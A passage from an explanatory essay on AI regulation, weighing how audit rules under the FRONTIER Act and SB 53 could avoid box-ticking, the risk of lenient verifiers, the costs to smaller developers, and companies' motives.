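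Critics of such rules expect companies to follow the wording without achieving the purpose. Barkett and colleagues partly agree and think new rules alone are unlikely to be enough. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance group Fathom and supports the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that "freezing them in place won't work". He prefers a competitive market of private verifiers who are accountable for real-world results.

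Lawmakers can reduce box-ticking by requiring results instead of procedures. For example, they could require a company to show that its checks catch most of the faults an outsider has planted. That is hard to fake with paperwork, and the outsider can plant faults that are harder to find as models improve. Freedman's market would also need a safeguard, because verifiers who compete for companies' business may be lenient to win it. A regulator could assign verifiers to companies, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Paperwork is still useful, because the NTSB needed Alaska Airlines' old maintenance records to trace how the airline had lengthened its maintenance intervals.

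Rules can also favor established companies, because an audit that costs $5 million is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion and 10% for one that takes in $50 million. Lawmakers have tried to avoid this by exempting smaller developers. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, said it focused on only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These exemptions solve most of the problem, but they also let a small company with a very dangerous model avoid the strictest checks.

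Another concern is that audits could expose trade secrets, as the industry group NetChoice warned of the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Confidentiality rules for auditors would address much of that concern, but a company may still not want outsiders to see its weaknesses.

Large companies that want rules mainly to keep out competitors can be expected to favor costly paperwork and oppose anything that could stop their own releases. A large company's position on the government's power to block a model is therefore better evidence of its motives than its support for audits.
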